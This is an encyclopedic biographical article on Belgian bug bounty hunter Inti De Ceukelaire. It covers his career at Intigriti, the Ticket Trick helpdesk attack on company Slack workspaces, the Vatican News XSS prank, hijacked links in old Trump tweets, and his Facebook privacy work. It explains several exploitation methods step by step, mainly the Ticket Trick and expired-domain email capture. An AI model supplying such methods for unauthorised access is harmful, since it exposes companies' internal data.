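# Inti De Ceukelaire: hacker, bug bounty hunter and chief hacker officer of Intigriti

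## From teenage bug reports to chief hacker officer

Inti De Ceukelaire is a Belgian hacker from Aalst, a town in Flanders, who looks for security flaws in other people's systems and reports them to the owners. He became widely known in September 2017 for the Ticket Trick, a method of getting into companies' internal chat through their helpdesks. He has also drawn attention with stunts such as a false news item on a Vatican website. Since about 2018 he has worked for Intigriti, a Belgian company that connects organisations with outside hackers. He first ran its community of hackers and later became its chief hacker officer.

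De Ceukelaire hunts for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a system that let someone do or see what they should not. Some organisations offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report vulnerabilities under published rules. Journalists usually call the people who take up these offers "ethical hackers". De Ceukelaire dislikes the phrase and calls himself a hacker because, as he put it in Computing's *‘Everyone should learn to hack’*, nobody looks for an "ethical pharmacist" either.

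### A console, Google and Metallica

Most of what is public about De Ceukelaire's start comes from his own accounts years later. He told the technology magazine Computable in 2023 that when he was fourteen, his mother gave him a PlayStation Portable for Christmas, although he had clearly asked for a Nintendo. He still wanted to play Nintendo's games on it, so he needed a jailbreak, a modification that removes the maker's limits on what a device will run. He couldn't find one for his version.

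*Meet the Hacker*, an interview published by Detectify, a company that sells security scanning, describes what he did next. An online guide told readers to crash the console and post the crash log, the technical record of the failure, on a forum. He tried custom fonts, video previews and subtitles, but nothing happened. Then he built a web page with a very long run of the letter A as its title and saved it as a bookmark, which crashed the console.

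He had stumbled on a buffer overflow. A program reserves a fixed amount of memory for a piece of text. If it never checks the length, a longer text spills into the memory next door, and where that memory determines what the processor runs next, someone who picks the right characters can make the device run code of their own. De Ceukelaire understood none of this at the time and could not read his own crash log. By his account it vanished from the forum, a private message explained to him what he had found, and people there helped him write an exploit, the code that puts a flaw to use. (In the Detectify version he bought the console himself, so the small print of these anecdotes is not to be leaned on.)

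He next found a few bugs in Google's services when he was fifteen, he said in SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*. He corresponded with an engineer who didn't know his age, and Google fixed the bugs in about a week. He told Detectify that he started on bug bounties in 2011, when Google had only just opened its programme. He told Computable that he received $1,200 from Google at sixteen, more than he had ever earned from his student job in a supermarket. *A Conversation with Inti De Ceukelaire* (2025), a blog post about another interview, puts his first bounty at €100.

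His age helps reconcile the dates. Intigriti's *Inti De Ceukelaire voted “IT Person of the Year”* (2020) gives his age as 25 in mid-September 2020, so he was fifteen or sixteen for most of 2011 and got the console at Christmas 2008 or 2009. The order of the payments is less clear. SecurityWeek mentions no payment for the first Google reports, and the blog post does not tie the €100 to Google. He may therefore have reported bugs at fifteen, earned a small bounty somewhere, and received his first large one from Google at sixteen. That order is a reconstruction, though, and the Computable interview makes the $1,200 sound like the beginning of his paid work.

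According to SecurityWeek, "a year or so later" De Ceukelaire found a vulnerability in one of the websites of Metallica, a metal band he was a great fan of, and reported it. The band invited him on stage in front of thousands of people and signed his keyboard. *The world of ethical hacking and cybersecurity with Inti De Ceukelaire*, a podcast episode hosted by Derek E. Silva, places this at a rock festival. None of these accounts names the festival or quotes anyone from the band, so the story rests on his word. A speaker biography at the security company Fortinet lists "hacking Metallica" among his awareness pranks, which is an odd description of a bug he reported privately and the band received courteously.

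In coordinated disclosure, a hacker reports a vulnerability privately and allows time for a fix before publishing it. No bounty is required, and Metallica thanked De Ceukelaire in another way. But a hacker who tests a system without an invitation depends on the goodwill of whoever opens the email. Some companies mistake the message for a scam and ignore it. Another of De Ceukelaire's early reports, to a large organisation, ended in court.

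De Ceukelaire's rule is to ask for permission before he publishes. He once reported a behaviour to Facebook that the company did not regard as a flaw. He thought people ought to know about it, so he asked whether he could write about it and published once Facebook had agreed. After reporters started calling, Facebook fixed the problem and paid him a bounty. He told Detectify that he felt a little bad about the money because it made the blog post look like a threat.

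### Why he reads the manual

His first paid reports took little skill. They usually concerned cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw in which a website displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so that another person's browser runs the text as code. The standard test is a harmless snippet that opens a pop-up window. De Ceukelaire, who compared himself to a factory worker, copied such snippets and pasted them into websites, knowing he would be paid if a pop-up appeared.

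He had no training in security and went from secondary school into a job in radio. He learned by trying things and failing. He argues that this gave him deeper knowledge in places, because he tested assumptions that a trained engineer would have skipped. Looking back through his reports on HackerOne, an American bug bounty platform, he judged those from 2014 to be poor and those from 2015 a bit better. His work improved quickly after he began attending live hacking events in 2016, where a platform brings hackers together to attack its clients' systems for a few days. He also credits the payouts, since a report with a well-built demonstration earned far more than a sloppy one. He therefore learned partly alongside other hackers, although he says that books and other hackers turn people into copies.

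A bug bounty platform runs bounty programmes for its clients and passes on the hackers' reports. SecurityWeek dates the mainstream business to 2012, with HackerOne and Bugcrowd. It dates the European platforms YesWeHack to 2015 and Intigriti to 2016. The client sets the scope, meaning the systems that hackers may test, and makes the final decision on payment. Payments vary widely. When the takeover of a company's abandoned web addresses was a new type of flaw, some companies paid $100 for it and others $10,000.

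A duplicate is a report of a flaw that another hacker has already reported. Beginners who follow the same checklist as everybody else will find the same flaws, but later. Mainly to avoid duplicates, De Ceukelaire stopped searching for XSS and other textbook vulnerabilities and went after business logic flaws, in which every part works as designed but the combination permits something nobody intended.

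A trick he played at music festivals shows the idea without computers. Visitors got a token for one free pint of beer. He broke his in two and asked for half a pint for half a token. The staff accepted the half token but poured a full pint, so he could use the other half to get a second. Charging half a token for half a pint is fair, and pouring a full pint instead of a half is harmless by itself, but together they let him get two pints for one token. The trick is also social engineering, the manipulation of people, which is how SecurityWeek classes it.

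With software, he starts from a scenario and works backwards. He picks a function he expects to be flawed, such as the automatic handling of undeliverable email, maps the possible cases on paper, and only then looks for the bug that would make an attack work. Many of these ideas come to nothing, which he accepts because the approach leaves him with little competition. In 2019 he also expected it to outlast automated scanners, which were good at finding XSS but mostly lacked the context to recognise a logic flaw. He was talking to a scanner vendor at the time and admitted he was giving it some free promotion. He also called bug bounties "a really expensive scanner" for companies that use them to find simple flaws.

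He still reports XSS when he runs into it, preferably in unusual places. The standard for email addresses allows comments inside an address, so he tried putting code in the comment. He also sent companies one-cent bank transfers with code in the description field, hoping it would run in their accounting software. It ran inside the bank's systems instead, and the bank had no bounty programme.

By 2023, De Ceukelaire spent more of his work reading than hacking. He told Computable that he often reads a technical standard from start to finish for several hours before he touches the target, and that the hacking may then take ten minutes. Many internet standards are more than thirty years old and now serve purposes their designers never had in mind. A flaw in a standard is harder to fix than a flaw in one company's product, because it may appear in every product that follows the standard, and changing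 the standard affects them all.

His other favourite place to look for bugs is where two products connect. Each is secure on its own, but the supplier assumes that the customer's developer has checked something, and the developer assumes that the supplier has. De Ceukelaire calls this the shadow side of responsibility, and says giants like Google and Facebook can be worse than ordinary companies because they consist of so many separate islands. He also looks for code written in a hurry on a Friday afternoon, leftovers from a company's first prototype, and features built for a single customer, which bring in money and then go untested for years.

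### From Studio Brussel to Intigriti

Hacking was not De Ceukelaire's job in 2017. He worked by day as a "digital creative coder" at the radio station Studio Brussel, where he did some programming and social media work but no security, according to De Cremer's *Hello from the other side. Interview with a bug bounty hunter* (2017). He hacked for a few hours a week at most, at the table, on the couch or in bed, and kept it separate from his work for fear of losing his creativity. He had been working on one target for more than two years. The Next Web's *Ethical hacker Inti de Ceukelaire on why he does what he does* (2017) reported that he had already found flaws at Facebook, Yahoo and Google.

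He introduced himself to De Cremer as a bug bounty hunter "at Intigriti and Hackerone", meaning that he used both platforms. He joined Intigriti's staff some months later. In the Detectify interview, which SecuritySenses (2019) lists under May 2019, he said he had been there for about a year, so he started around the spring of 2018.

He did not found the company. Stijn Jans did, in 2016, after four years as managing partner of a firm named The Security Factor, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle's *Leading global bug bounty platform*. De Ceukelaire says he read in the newspaper that a fellow townsman had started a bug bounty platform with a name remarkably like his own, and got curious. (The name has nothing to do with him, he assured Computable.)

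In September 2020 Intigriti called him Head of Hackers, while Computable's *Hacker De Ceukelaire is IT Person of the Year* (2020) called him "hacker community manager" on the same day. He was chief hacker officer by 6 December 2023, the date of the Cyber Security Coalition's *2023 winners* (2023). Chief hacker officer and Head of Hackers were separate roles by August 2024, when Intigriti sent both De Ceukelaire and its Head of Hackers, who goes by r0adrunn3r, to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas (Intigriti, 2024).

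He still held the post in January 2026, when Barlow (2026) interviewed him and Jans, Intigriti's founder and CEO, for *Reflecting on 2025, shaping 2026. A fireside chat with Intigriti leadership*. But on 2 September 2026, Intigriti introduced him as "Founding Member" in a post about his latest conference talk. That may be a courtesy to an early employee, or it may mean that he has given up the executive post. Intigriti does not seem to have announced any change.

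In his earlier job, De Ceukelaire mostly mediated between hackers and clients. When a report went unfixed for two months, he could see causes that the hacker couldn't, such as staffing problems at the client or nobody there knowing how to make the repair. Some clients arrived with $10,000 for bounties and ran out, and he had to explain this to hackers who had already done the work. When Intigriti lowered a report's severity rating, he sometimes phoned the hacker to say why. He also recruited, encouraging penetration testers (professionals who test a system for a set fee) to try bounties. Language also limits who takes part, since few hackers will examine a website that exists only in Portuguese. A platform therefore does better to match hackers to programmes than to invite them at random.

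As chief hacker officer, he has been more of a public face. Barlow's summary of his 2025 lists events, reports and articles. De Ceukelaire was proudest of a set of coins for DEF CON with a puzzle hard enough to occupy hackers for a weekend. For 2026, he had submitted new research to several conferences and hoped "to simply hack more", which suggests the job had left him less time for hacking than he wanted.

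Intigriti raised €4.14 million in its first investment round in the summer of 2020, and Welcome to the Jungle lists a further $24.2 million in April 2022. The company counted more than 17,000 hackers in September 2020, and De Ceukelaire gave a figure of 70,000 in early 2023. A hacker in the Netherlands had recently been caught stealing data, but he said this had never happened with any of Intigriti's hackers and pointed to the platform's background checks and rankings. Yahoo opened a public programme on the platform in September 2023, and Barlow names Arm, Splunk, Dropbox and Nvidia among the clients and partners of 2025. Intigriti also sells penetration tests. Fortinet's biography calls it the largest vulnerability disclosure platform in Europe, and the Cyber Security Coalition's *Cyber Security Young Professional of the Year* credits De Ceukelaire with managing the largest network of ethical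 hackers in the world, but neither gives figures for competitors.

### Three awards

In August 2018, De Ceukelaire, under the name intidc, won the award that counts most among hackers, Most Valuable Hacker at HackerOne's H1-702 event. HackerOne's *H1-702 2018 makes history with over $500K in bounties paid!* describes five nights in a Las Vegas hotel where more than 75 hackers attacked five targets, including the United States Marine Corps. They submitted 915 reports, of which 607 were valid, and the clients paid $539,712, or about $890 per valid report. If he did join Intigriti that spring, he won at a competitor's event. That would not have been strange, since he was still hunting on other platforms in 2019.

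Other hackers won HackerOne's three other overall awards, which were for the most reputation points, the most valid bugs and the best signal (roughly, the share of reports worth having). HackerOne gives no criterion for Most Valuable Hacker and does not say who chose the winner. Clients and HackerOne staff picked the best hacker of each night, so they may have picked the overall winner too. In 2020 the magazine Computable called the event the unofficial world championship of hacking, and by 2023 it had dropped the "unofficial", though this was a large event run by a single company.

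Computable named De Ceukelaire its IT Person of the Year on 15 September 2020. The magazine drew up a list of 55 Belgian candidates and let the public vote. Intigriti called those votes "decisive", but under Computable's rules the editors choose the winner and take the votes into account. Computable originally billed the prize as the one for 2019 and planned to present it in March 2020, but its later list of winners, in Computable (2020), lists him under 2020. Its interview with him gives the year as 2021, which is most likely a mistake.

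In December 2023, De Ceukelaire won the Young Cyber Security Professional of the Year award at the Belgium Cyber Security Awards, which the Cyber Security Coalition, a Belgian industry body, organises with the professional association ISACA Belgium and the magazine Data News. The Coalition's *2023 Jury* describes the jurors as independent experts, though they included the heads of both the Coalition and ISACA Belgium. According to the Coalition's *Belgium Cyber Security Awards 2023 Announces Esteemed Winners* (2023), the jury praised him for looking at security from the attacker's side and for working to make hacking accepted as a legitimate activity in a country that had tended to see it as a potential crime.

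## The Ticket Trick: how a helpdesk opened company chat

In 2017, many companies used Slack, or Microsoft's similar service Yammer, for internal conversations. An administrator could invite employees individually or let anyone join who had an email address at the company's domain (the part after the @ sign). With the second option, a newcomer entered a company address, the chat service emailed a verification link to it, and whoever clicked the link became a member.

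This check assumes that only employees can read mail sent to the company's domain. That is usually true, because the company decides who gets a mailbox, but at some addresses software receives the mail and displays it on a web page that outsiders can sometimes read. De Ceukelaire found two ways to exploit this and called the method the Ticket Trick, after the "tickets" in which helpdesks file requests. He told De Cremer that the idea came to him on his sofa, over a beer, while he was thinking of ways into Slack. He had picked Slack because it often held sensitive information and sometimes required only a valid company address.

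### The GitLab report

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and keep a list of "issues", such as bugs and requests, for each project. Anyone can open a project. In 2017, GitLab gave project owners an email address that turned any message sent to it into a new issue in the project. The address contained a secret token, a string of characters that outsiders could not guess, and ended in @gitlab.com, like the addresses of GitLab's own staff.

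Anyone with an @gitlab.com address could join GitLab's Slack, so De Ceukelaire opened a GitLab project and signed up to Slack with the project's email address. Slack sent its verification message there, GitLab's software turned the message into an issue, and De Ceukelaire opened the issue and clicked the link. The secret token did not stop him because it was his own. He then only had to set up two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. He could register his own device because the account was new, whereas a thief trying to enter an existing account would need the owner's second proof.

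He reported this through HackerOne on 3 April 2017. In *Ability to abuse GitLab email issue creation for service verification* (intidc, 2017), filed under his hacker name, he told GitLab that he had gained access to dozens of channels that might contain sensitive information. He took a screenshot of some of them as proof. He wrote that he had not joined or read any channel and had deleted his account immediately, though this rests on his word. The report has a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Such scores measure what an attacker could do with a flaw, so his restraint would not have lowered it.

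De Ceukelaire suggested three fixes. GitLab could admit people to Slack by invitation only, as Facebook did. It could require single sign-on, a central company login for many services, as PayPal did. Or it could move the issue addresses to a separate mail domain such as @reply.gitlab.com.

Invitations and single sign-on would be quick, he wrote, but they "aren't waterproof". They would protect Slack, but the outsider could still use a working @gitlab.com address to join Yammer, Facebook Workplace or any other service that trusted the domain. With a separate domain for automated mail, the outsider would get only a @reply.gitlab.com address, which a service that admits @gitlab.com would not automatically accept. Airbnb, LinkedIn and GitHub already kept their automated mail separate, he told The Next Web (*This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk*, 2017).

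GitLab quickly made its Slack invitation-only, but the separate domain took eleven months. In March 2018, GitLab announced that it would move the addresses to @incoming.gitlab.com because an attacker could abuse the old ones (GitLab, 2018). The delay is understandable, since users had built the old addresses into their own aliases and mail filters, and GitLab had to reach those still using them. It set the final cut-off for "April 31, 2018", a date that does not exist. *GitLab's Service Desk allows spoofing issue creator via reply-to email header* (rijalrojan, 2021), a report of a different flaw, gives an address at the new domain, which shows that the move went ahead.

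### Support desks that trusted any address

Few companies give their users email addresses as GitLab did, but most have a support address. Helpdesk software turns each message to that address into a ticket, and customers can often log in to a help centre to read their tickets. The software uses the sender's address to determine whose ticket it is, so it has to verify that people who open a customer account own the address they give.

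Some companies' helpdesks did not verify email addresses, so an outsider could open an account under somebody else's address and read whatever that person had written to support. De Ceukelaire opened an account under the address from which Slack sent its verification messages. He signed up to the Slack of Vimeo, a video site, with Vimeo's support address. Slack's verification message arrived at Vimeo's helpdesk as a ticket from Slack, and he could read it.

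All the helpdesk products he tested verified email addresses, but the check usually disappeared when a company connected its own customer login, because the product treated addresses from that login as already verified. He also found flaws in Kayako and Zendesk that let him bypass the check where it was switched on. The Next Web reported that half of the support applications he examined had the basic weakness, but did not say how many he examined.

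The same weakness put social media accounts at risk. SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* explains that some companies had registered on Twitter and elsewhere with their support address. An outsider could ask Twitter to reset the company's password and then find the reset link in the help centre. De Ceukelaire read Twitter's reset messages this way.

Chat was probably the more valuable target, because staff were careless there. De Ceukelaire told SecurityWeek that internal assessments of the damage had found passwords, company secrets and customer information in channels open to the whole team. Slack also had a search feature that showed which workspaces an email address could join, so an intruder did not need to know a company's workspace beforehand.

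### Who fixed what

Slack was the least at fault, as De Ceukelaire acknowledged, but it did the most to fix the problem. It began adding a random token to the sender's address of its verification messages, so an outsider could no longer predict the address and open a helpdesk account under it in advance. This protected every company on Slack against the support-desk method, including those unaware of the problem. Slack also paid De Ceukelaire a bounty at its critical level, although the faulty systems belonged to others.

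The token did not stop the method he had used at GitLab, which works regardless of who sent the message because the outsider controls the address that receives it. The token also did not protect accounts at services other than Slack.

Microsoft did nothing about Yammer. A representative told The Next Web that the technique was not a security vulnerability because the attacker first had to compromise an account. But De Ceukelaire opened new accounts rather than breaking into existing ones, using email addresses whose incoming messages he could read through other software. Microsoft could have argued more plausibly that Yammer worked as intended and that companies should protect their own email. Slack made its change even though it could have argued the same.

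Vimeo responded promptly and paid $2,000. After the news broke, worried customers contacted SherpaDesk, a small helpdesk vendor. The company assured them in *Ticket Trick hack protection for small businesses* that its managers were following developments and working to make sure its product was not vulnerable. De Ceukelaire told De Cremer that he was satisfied with most companies' responses but that some did not care. He also said that nobody had sued him, though he thought someone probably would have ten years earlier.

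He also advised companies to verify an email address before showing anyone its tickets, and to receive tickets on a subdomain that their chat service does not accept for sign-up, according to a summary by the security blog Secplicity. He advised makers of business software to randomise the address they send email from, as Slack had done.

### Dozens or hundreds

De Ceukelaire disclosed the trick in September 2017, more than five months after the GitLab report, in a blog post titled "How I hacked hundreds of companies through their helpdesk". The Next Web covered it on 21 September, and a day later it was the top story in HackerOne's daily newsletter.

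The title claims more than the reporting supports. SecurityWeek wrote that De Ceukelaire had used the flaw to hack dozens of organisations and had determined that it could affect hundreds. De Cremer likewise wrote that he had contacted dozens of companies and vendors about a problem that affected hundreds. The Next Web's headline repeated the claim in his title, but its article describes break-ins at two named companies, GitLab and Vimeo. Dozens is therefore the better figure for the companies he got into, while hundreds is his estimate of how many were exposed. He does not seem to have published a list or a method of counting.

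De Ceukelaire told De Cremer that the bug had earned him more than $20,000 in all, over half of which went to taxes. A figure of $8,000 had circulated on Reddit. At Vimeo's rate, $20,000 would be about ten bounties, but Slack may have paid much more and many companies pay nothing, so the total doesn't show how many companies were involved.

### Publishing with the hole still open

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company can fix the problem, but here each affected company had to change its own settings. De Ceukelaire could not write to all of them or be sure which were exposed without trying the trick on them. By publishing, he let companies he had never heard of check whether they were exposed.

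Each private report told a few more people how the trick worked, and after months of reporting he also feared that someone would leak or abuse it. He admitted that he could have kept quiet and gone on collecting bounties. That would have paid him better, but more and more people would have learned the trick.

But the trick took very little skill, and anyone who read his post could try it. The method used at GitLab still worked, and Yammer had made no changes. De Ceukelaire conceded that some companies might still get hacked, but said they would be "only a small minority" because of Slack's tokens.

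As further reassurance, De Ceukelaire told The Next Web that only one person can register a given address with a service, and that he had never found one already taken. This is decent evidence that no earlier intruder had used the trick on the companies he tested. But it doesn't cover the companies he hadn't tested, and after publication a malicious reader could use the trick on any vulnerable company whose administrators had not yet acted.

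He was probably right to publish. He had waited more than five months and had first persuaded Slack to close the easiest route for all its customers, and the remaining companies could not fix a problem they did not know about. The post also brought in help. According to *Scary Tickets*, an undated follow-up by another hacker, several hackers then found the flaw at companies with bounty programmes and reported it, and companies began to fix it. None of the coverage describes a criminal using the Ticket Trick, though anyone secretly reading a company's chat would have tried to avoid notice.

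### The trick returns

His estimate that only a small minority of companies were vulnerable did not hold up once others varied the method. *Scary Tickets* describes how a hacker and two friends studied the way Zendesk and a rival, Help Scout, match incoming emails to tickets. They found ways to get a verification message filed under a ticket they could already read. Of about 25 companies they tested, 20 were vulnerable. They had looked for companies that used these products, so the 80% rate does not apply to companies in general, but it shows how little the 2017 advice had changed the way companies set up their helpdesks.

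They could bypass Slack's own verification message, which the random token protected, by obtaining a Google account in the name of a company's support address. Many services let people sign in with Google and checked only the domain of the address. They entered an internal monitoring tool at GitLab, among other systems. De Ceukelaire had warned GitLab in 2017 that locking down Slack would leave other services open to anyone who could still get a company address.

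After companies complained about these reports, Zendesk began sending mail from "no-reply" addresses, which many services use for verification, to spam. In December 2023, Truffle Security's *Google OAuth is broken (sort of)* noted that an outsider could still, in principle, use a support address and a Google account to get into a company's Slack and Zoom.

In 2024 a fifteen-year-old who publishes as daniel found a new flaw in Zendesk that let outsiders use forged email to access other people's support tickets. He reported it to Zendesk's bounty programme, which turned him down. In the reply, quoted by Fisher (2024) in *Hacker Exposes Zendesk Security Flaw, Accesses Confidential Customer Info*, the programme acknowledged that unauthorised access to tickets was serious, but its rules excluded bounties for failures of the standards that detect forged senders.

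Daniel then came across De Ceukelaire's 2017 post and realised that someone who could read a company's tickets might also get into its Slack. The random tokens still protected Slack's own verification messages. But Slack had since added sign-in through Google and Apple, which did not randomise their sender addresses. Zendesk's filter stopped Google's messages but let Apple's through. Daniel guessed that Zendesk had introduced the filter because of the Ticket Trick. *Scary Tickets*, written by someone whose reports led to the change, gives the later research as the direct cause.

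Daniel spent about a week reporting the bug to individual companies and earned more than $50,000 from them. Some switched off the affected feature at once, while others told him it was Zendesk's problem. Zendesk then reopened his report, asked him to keep it confidential, and confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024. NVD's *CVE-2024-49193 Detail* (2024), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same date. Daniel's write-up claims that the bug affected more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, but gives no count. It also repeats the claim in the title of the 2017 post, by then the accepted version, that De Ceukelaire got into the Slack workspaces of hundreds of companies.

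Zendesk refused to pay Daniel. In its public statement, it reported no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw and accused him of violating "key ethical principles" by contacting third parties before a fix. The accusation has some merit, because Daniel took the Slack attack to Zendesk's customers without first telling Zendesk about it. But Zendesk had already rejected his report twice, the second time after he asked for a Zendesk employee to look at it, and no fix was on the way when he began writing to customers. De Ceukelaire had also spent months warning companies one at a time, and Slack had rewarded him for it.

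The same statement advised companies to receive support mail on a subdomain, essentially what De Ceukelaire had proposed to GitLab seven years earlier. Zendesk let its customers decide whether to do this and whether to verify the people who write in. In October 2025, its communications director told Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, that Zendesk recommends accepting tickets only from verified users. Some customers still preferred to accept tickets from anyone, she said, and the sender of such a ticket could give any email address.

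## Public stunts and privacy disclosures

De Ceukelaire explained the Ticket Trick in a long blog post. He has made other points with public jokes. In the best known, Pope Francis appeared to declare that God was an onion.

### The Lord is an onion

In December 2017, the Vatican launched Vatican News, a website meant to bring together its radio, television and newspaper. De Ceukelaire, who likes to look at the technology behind big new sites, found a cross-site scripting flaw in it that he called "pretty obvious".

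Some flaws of this type let an attacker store code on the website, which then sends it to every visitor to the page. The Next Web explained that the flaw at Vatican News was "reflected". The attacker puts the code in a link, and the site copies it into the page it sends back, so only people who open that link see the result.

De Ceukelaire reported the flaw to the webmaster. According to SecurityWeek's later profile, he did so twice, but in February 2018 he told both The Next Web and the Catholic news site Crux (2018) that he had written nine times, and the figure he gave at the time is more likely to be right. Something on the site changed after his first message, which he took as proof that somebody was reading his emails. After weeks of silence, he warned the Vatican that he would go public unless it at least considered a fix by 7 February.

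On 8 February he tweeted a link and a screenshot of a Vatican News page with the headline "Pope Francis: The Lord is an Onion". In the text, which SecurityWeek quotes, the Pope was excited to announce that heaven on earth had been discovered in Aalst. God would therefore take the nickname of the town's inhabitants, "onions". De Ceukelaire added in Dutch that these were the Pope's words, not his own.

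The website never carried the false story, but people who opened De Ceukelaire's link saw it on what looked like an official page. He told Crux that he "didn't really alter or hack the website" and had only found an easy way to make it seem so. The Next Web supports this, reporting that a search of Vatican News for "pope" and "onion" returned nothing. Later descriptions are less precise. SecurityWeek wrote that he "planted" the announcement, and Fortinet's speaker biography credits him with "manipulating the Vatican's website". A criminal could have used the same flaw to send visitors to a site with malware.

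De Ceukelaire said that the Vatican fixed the flaw a few hours after his tweet and that he then took down a domain he had used for the prank. The Vatican's communications department did not answer Crux's request for comment, but an anonymous official confirmed the hack and said it was "being taken seriously".

De Ceukelaire meant the joke for his Dutch-speaking followers and told Crux that it "wasn't really supposed to leave my country". But the Pope had condemned fake news as satanic only a month before, which probably helped the story spread. De Ceukelaire, a Catholic, said he regretted having to send the message this way.

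### A carnival song in Trump's tweet

De Ceukelaire did not crack Donald Trump's Twitter account, although Computable introduced him in a 2023 interview as the man who once "cracked" it. Reports from January 2017 describe a trick that did not require access to the account.

In April 2012, Trump tweeted that he would speak at the National Achievers Congress in San Jose and linked to the event's website, nac2012.com. The domain's registration later lapsed. According to *Belgian Hacker Hijacks Old Donald Trump Tweet, Links It To Carnival Video* (Schenk, 2017), De Ceukelaire registered it on 22 January 2017, two days after Trump became president. This let him send anyone who clicked Trump's link to a YouTube video of a carnival song in the Aalst dialect about a holiday in Russia and the women the singer meets there. The lyrics do not mention Trump, but he is the tourist in the animation.

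Twitter also displays a preview of a linked page inside the tweet. Barth explains in *Researcher buys URLs in old Trump tweets* that De Ceukelaire replaced the old preview with his video by using the company's card validator, a tool that makes Twitter scan a page again. Readers therefore saw Trump's words from 2012 above a video mocking him. De Ceukelaire could not change those words or post as Trump.

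De Ceukelaire told a Belgian newspaper, quoted in VRT NWS's *Fleming hacks Trump tweet*, that the debate about fake news gave him the idea one evening. He collected the links from Trump's tweets and had them open automatically. Whenever a site failed to load, he checked whether its domain was for sale. He bought four domains in all. Schenk (2017) reported in *Belgian Hacker Makes Donald Trump Tweet About My Little Pony* that a second tweet soon showed a video for a My Little Pony fan convention, and that De Ceukelaire claimed to have altered at least three tweets.

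He gave two reasons. He told Barth that the technique "could be a great tool to spread malware or fake news". He told The Verge, in remarks that The Daily Dot quoted, that he was getting even with Trump for calling Brussels a "hellhole". The second reason better explains his choice of song. He started on the links straight away, so he is unlikely to have given Twitter much warning. None of these reports mentions a response from Twitter or Trump, and the altered tweet was still online when The Daily Dot wrote about it.

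In 2018, Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, mistook the same kind of trick for a break-in. He had left out a space after a full stop in a tweet, which accidentally created a link, and the link led to a page calling Trump a traitor. Giuliani accused Twitter of letting someone "invade" his tweet, which the company denied, according to Reisinger (2018). Another hacker, Victor Gevers from the Netherlands, did get into Trump's account in 2020. The White House denied it, but International Business Times reported that Dutch prosecutors were satisfied he had done so. De Ceukelaire's trick only required buying a domain that nobody else wanted, with no need to log in as Trump.

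### More than a hundred forgotten domains

An expired domain can do more damage if people once used it for email. The new owner can receive any email still sent to the old addresses, including password-reset messages for accounts that staff opened with those addresses. Like the Ticket Trick, this works because many services treat control of an address as proof of identity.

In 2024, De Ceukelaire bought more than 100 expired domains that had belonged to governments and hospitals, and the old email addresses gave him access to sensitive information. *Why it is best not to let your domain expire*, published by DNS Belgium, which manages .be domains, reports this but does not estimate how many people's information was at risk. A .be domain spends 40 days in quarantine after its owner stops paying, and then anyone can register it.

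DNS Belgium also describes how a hacker in the Netherlands intercepted police emails for six months after registering an old domain, and how thousands of youth care files leaked after a Dutch child welfare agency let its domain expire. It advises keeping a domain until the owner is certain that nobody uses it any more, since renewal costs very little.

According to DNS Belgium's *Guidelines for better cybersecurity in Belgium* (2025), De Ceukelaire's research report prompted it to work with the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national cybersecurity authority. They first wrote advice for local authorities, and by December 2025 they had added guidelines focused on email security, including standards that help receiving systems detect forged senders. Someone who has legitimately registered an abandoned domain can send email from it without forging the sender, so a town hall that follows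 these standards still has to keep paying for its old domains.

### What Facebook would tell anyone who asked

De Ceukelaire's other privacy work from this period mostly concerned Facebook. In January 2017, a couple of weeks before the Trump stunt, he made headlines in Belgium by obtaining the mobile numbers of many Flemish celebrities and politicians through their Facebook accounts. The following month he released StalkScan, a website that showed how much a Facebook user revealed to others.

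StalkScan relied on Graph Search, a feature Facebook had introduced in 2013 and then stopped promoting. Graph Search could answer very specific questions about people, but few users knew how to phrase them, and it worked only in English. StalkScan visitors pasted in the address of someone's profile and clicked on a category. The site then built the right search link and opened Facebook's own results. The Outline listed some possible searches, such as photos of a person at age 22, events the person attended in 2016, and political parties that female relatives liked.

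StalkScan did not bypass privacy settings, so a stranger could not use it to see posts restricted to friends. It could, however, show information that people had only hidden from their profile pages. A reporter for the technology site Motherboard had a friend who had removed the list of events from their page so that stalkers could not easily find it, and the reporter found that StalkScan still displayed all the friend's past events.

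De Ceukelaire told Motherboard that the privacy problems of Graph Search were long known to specialists but had "never really reached the man on the street". He advised people to look themselves up from a friend's account and remove any tags, likes or photos they did not want others to find. Facebook replied that StalkScan merely redirected people to its existing search page, where they could see only what others had chosen to share with them. This was accurate, but De Ceukelaire objected that most people did not know what they had chosen to share. Belgium's top privacy official reportedly called for an investigation into whether Facebook adequately protected its users.

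StalkScan lasted more than two years, although The Next Web's *This creepy Facebook tool is revealing a LOT about you* (2017) predicted that it would not last long. In June 2019 Graph Search stopped working, and Motherboard found a notice on StalkScan's website that blamed changes by Facebook. Facebook confirmed to the news agency AFP that it had "paused" parts of Graph Search (Lever, 2019, *Amid privacy firestorm, Facebook curbs research tool*). StalkScan can't be given much credit for this, because the change came so long after its launch and Facebook faced so many other privacy complaints.

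The closure also hindered investigators who had used Graph Search to track suspected war criminals and human traffickers. Amnesty International's *How Facebook’s sudden change hinders human rights investigations* (2019) explains that the tool helped them work out where someone had filmed an airstrike or where a trafficking victim was last seen. Amnesty supported better privacy but objected that Facebook had dropped the functions without consulting the people who relied on them.

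### The NameTests leak

StalkScan displayed information that Facebook meant to be searchable, but the 2018 NameTests case involved an actual leak, which De Ceukelaire handled conventionally.

That spring, Facebook was in trouble because a quiz app had passed the data of 87 million users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. On 10 April, Facebook announced a Data Abuse Bounty, which rewarded people for reporting apps that misused users' data, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Nametests.Com’ Quiz App May Have Exposed the Data*. On 22 April, De Ceukelaire reported NameTests, the company behind quizzes such as "Which Disney Princess Are You?"

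People who took a NameTests quiz let the site fetch details from their Facebook profiles, which it then put in a JavaScript file. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a visitor's data on another, but they let sites load scripts from each other. Any website could therefore request the file and, if the visitor was logged in to NameTests, receive that visitor's details. De Ceukelaire set up a website to test this.

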